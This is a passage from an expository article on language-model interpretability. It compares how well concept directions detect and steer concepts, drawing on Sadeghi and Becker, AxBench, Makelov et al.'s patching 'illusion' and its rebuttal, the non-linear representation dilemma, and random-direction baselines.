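| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The second column comes from a control in which Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering, which they had not done in the main runs. The best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference in all six cases. Gemma's 130% is mostly due to a weak baseline, because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's own effect by two thirds.

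The control did overturn another finding. With the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma, and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the main comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as far along the path to the mean difference as the best detector. The 59 include ties, and layers of the same model aren't independent, so the result is consistent but amounts to far fewer than 59 separate confirmations.

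Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The directions at the detector end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and pushes along them could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong before reaching the same side effect, so they should steer much less than the mean difference does. Across the whole family, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. This is evidence that the later layers of these models don't behave like the ideal detector in the two-number example. However, the detectors came from a formula, and probes trained step by step might behave differently.

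### Carrying directions to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. They ran neutral texts through both models and fitted a linear map from each model's hidden states to the other's. To carry a steering direction from model A to model B, they applied the map from A to B. A detector built for A scores A's hidden states, so to use it on B, they first had to map B's hidden states to A's.

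Carried detectors kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own detector. For example, if the second model's detector has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried one has 0.89, they are 0.46 and 0.39 above the chance level of 0.5, so the carried detector keeps 85%. Carried mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the corresponding detector in 11 of 12 cases.

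The models may therefore be more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is modest. AUROCs near 1 leave little room for differences to show. On a scale that corrects for this, the detectors did better in only nine of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral texts, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the maps. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

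### Five hundred concepts

Truthfulness and sentiment are only two concepts, and they could be exceptions. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote the example texts, and each method learned from 144 of them per concept.

To score steering, a language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. A direction that fills an answer with bridges but ruins the grammar therefore scores nothing. These are the averages:

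| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. How well a direction detects a concept is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will steer.

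Unlike in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the mean difference was as good a detector as the probe, possibly because these concepts were easy to detect. A classifier that only counted words in the text reached an AUROC of 0.914, which left little room for a better direction to improve detection. None of the directions steered as well as asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

### A patch through a dormant unit

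So far, directions that detect a concept well have often been poor at steering the model's output. A direction can also change the output exactly as intended even though the model doesn't normally use it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with patching, which replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another input. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher gives the hidden state $h$ the projection that another input's hidden state $h'$ has:

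$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but dormant, since it is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

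Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden states (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along it, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0):

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2\times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The network behaves as though its input were 5. The first unit supplies the information about the input, the second supplies the connection to the output, and the third, which normally determines the output, doesn't change.

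This direction would pass several other tests. Projecting hidden states onto it reads the input perfectly. Deleting it reduces the output to 0 for every input, because deletion is a patch from an input of 0. Steering can work through a dormant unit even more easily, since adding 2 to the second unit alone also raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching the first two units completely exposes the problem. It gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so those units contribute nothing to the output on real inputs.

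Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. GPT-2 has to fill in "Mary", which it does partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers looked for the direction whose patch would best reverse the tracked order. They searched once among the 3,072 inner units of a feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and once in the running sum of layer outputs.

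In the table, 0% means that the patch left the model's preference for the right name unchanged, and more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average:

| What they patched | Inner units | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later parts can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole set of units | −8% | 123.6% |

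The direction among the inner units lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching all the inner units slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the running sum passed both tests. Directions like the one among the inner units should be easy to find, because the block compresses its 3,072 inner units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the block's weights with random matrices.

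### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the first result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that hidden states naturally vary in dimensions that later parts of the network ignore, so a useful direction can include some of that variation. In their view, the surprising patching results reflect how networks represent information and are not errors.

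Their main argument is that the test would also reject the right answer. In the copying network, they split the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), into a part that can't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would label even the unit that does the copying an illusion.

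The figure of 1.8 is wrong if a patch uses a direction of length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition. The rescaled remainder then gives the full 5. But the misleading direction has the same rescaled remainder and also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Patching whole units can distinguish them, but only if there is a reason to treat the first two units as a separate part. Makelov and colleagues concede that this division is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles. The division is much better justified in GPT-2, where the inner units and the running sum are separate steps of the computation.

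Wu and colleagues also object that the patch among the inner units changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that consistently shifts the odds by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. A stronger objection concerns their further experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, so the directions may have been overfitted.

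A successful patch shows that changing the model's activations along a direction can change its output, but not that the model normally passes the information along that direction.

### Maps that fit any network

Searching for a direction that produces the desired output is a form of fitting, and finding one is less informative when the search is more flexible. Some researchers test whether a network follows a particular algorithm by looking for a map between its hidden states and the algorithm's variables. They use the map to swap a variable's value between two inputs, then check whether the network gives the output that the algorithm would. Most of them allow only linear maps.

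Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs never produce the same hidden state, and that at every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.

Under these conditions, a hidden state identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. After the swap, the map can also select a hidden state that makes the network give the required output. The map itself then performs the algorithm. The proof doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so the researchers also tried to do so.

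One experiment used the task with Mary and John and an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. In Pythia models with random weights, flexible maps matched the algorithm in every test case, although those models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

On a simpler task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs both contained equal items or both contained unequal items. Linear maps matched the network to two algorithms much better in its early layers than in its third. This difference, which could have been taken as evidence of where the network computes the answer, disappeared with flexible maps. A third algorithm matched only about half the time even with flexible maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

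Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with powerful probes. An intervention doesn't remove it, because the researcher still chooses how to translate between the network and the concept. Linear maps are safer, but using only linear maps assumes that the network represents the information linearly. The success of linear maps is informative here because they failed on the random networks.

A steering vector computed as a mean difference is much less flexible than a direction found by searching for the largest effect, because nobody adjusts it to produce an output. The searched direction needs the stricter control, as the results with random matrices in GPT-2 show.

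### What to compare a steering effect with

Random directions are the simplest baseline, and an experiment by Sadeghi and Becker shows what they can reveal. They asked the same three models 4,000 factual questions and steered them towards "unknown", hoping that they would answer "I don't know" instead of making errors. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated the wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it did so in at least four. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of "I don't know" answers:

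| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | 5 | 4 | 2 |

When both directions caused the same amount of side effect, the "unknown" direction had a much larger effect than the random one, so its effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. The gap between its effects on uncertain and confident errors is weak evidence that it encodes uncertainty, because almost any disturbance can change uncertain answers. When the researchers increased the strength of the random direction, it also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones.

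Steering also corrected some errors on questions that the models could sometimes answer. It corrected 11% of these errors in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models, while random directions corrected 6% in Llama and 6% and 9% in the others. Without that comparison, the corrections might have looked like recovered knowledge.

An equal side effect on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the task itself, so researchers should measure both where they can. Several random directions are better than one because they show how much the effect varies by chance. A mean difference computed from shuffled labels is a harder test, since it tends to point along dimensions in which the hidden states actually vary. Directions for related concepts are an even harder test, because steering on one scale, such as beautiful–ugly, also shifts others, such as soft–hard.

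If a direction beats these baselines, the later layers respond to it in a way specific to the concept. Showing that the model normally uses the direction requires further tests, such as patching the whole part of the model that contains it, or removing the concept and refitting a probe to check that it is gone.

Weak steering is also not good evidence that a direction fails to detect a concept. In Llama, a direction close to the best detector for truthfulness had only 21% of the mean difference's steering effect, yet the best detector ranked true answers above false ones 96% of the time. Someone building a monitor would be wrong to replace that detector with the mean difference just because the latter steers better.
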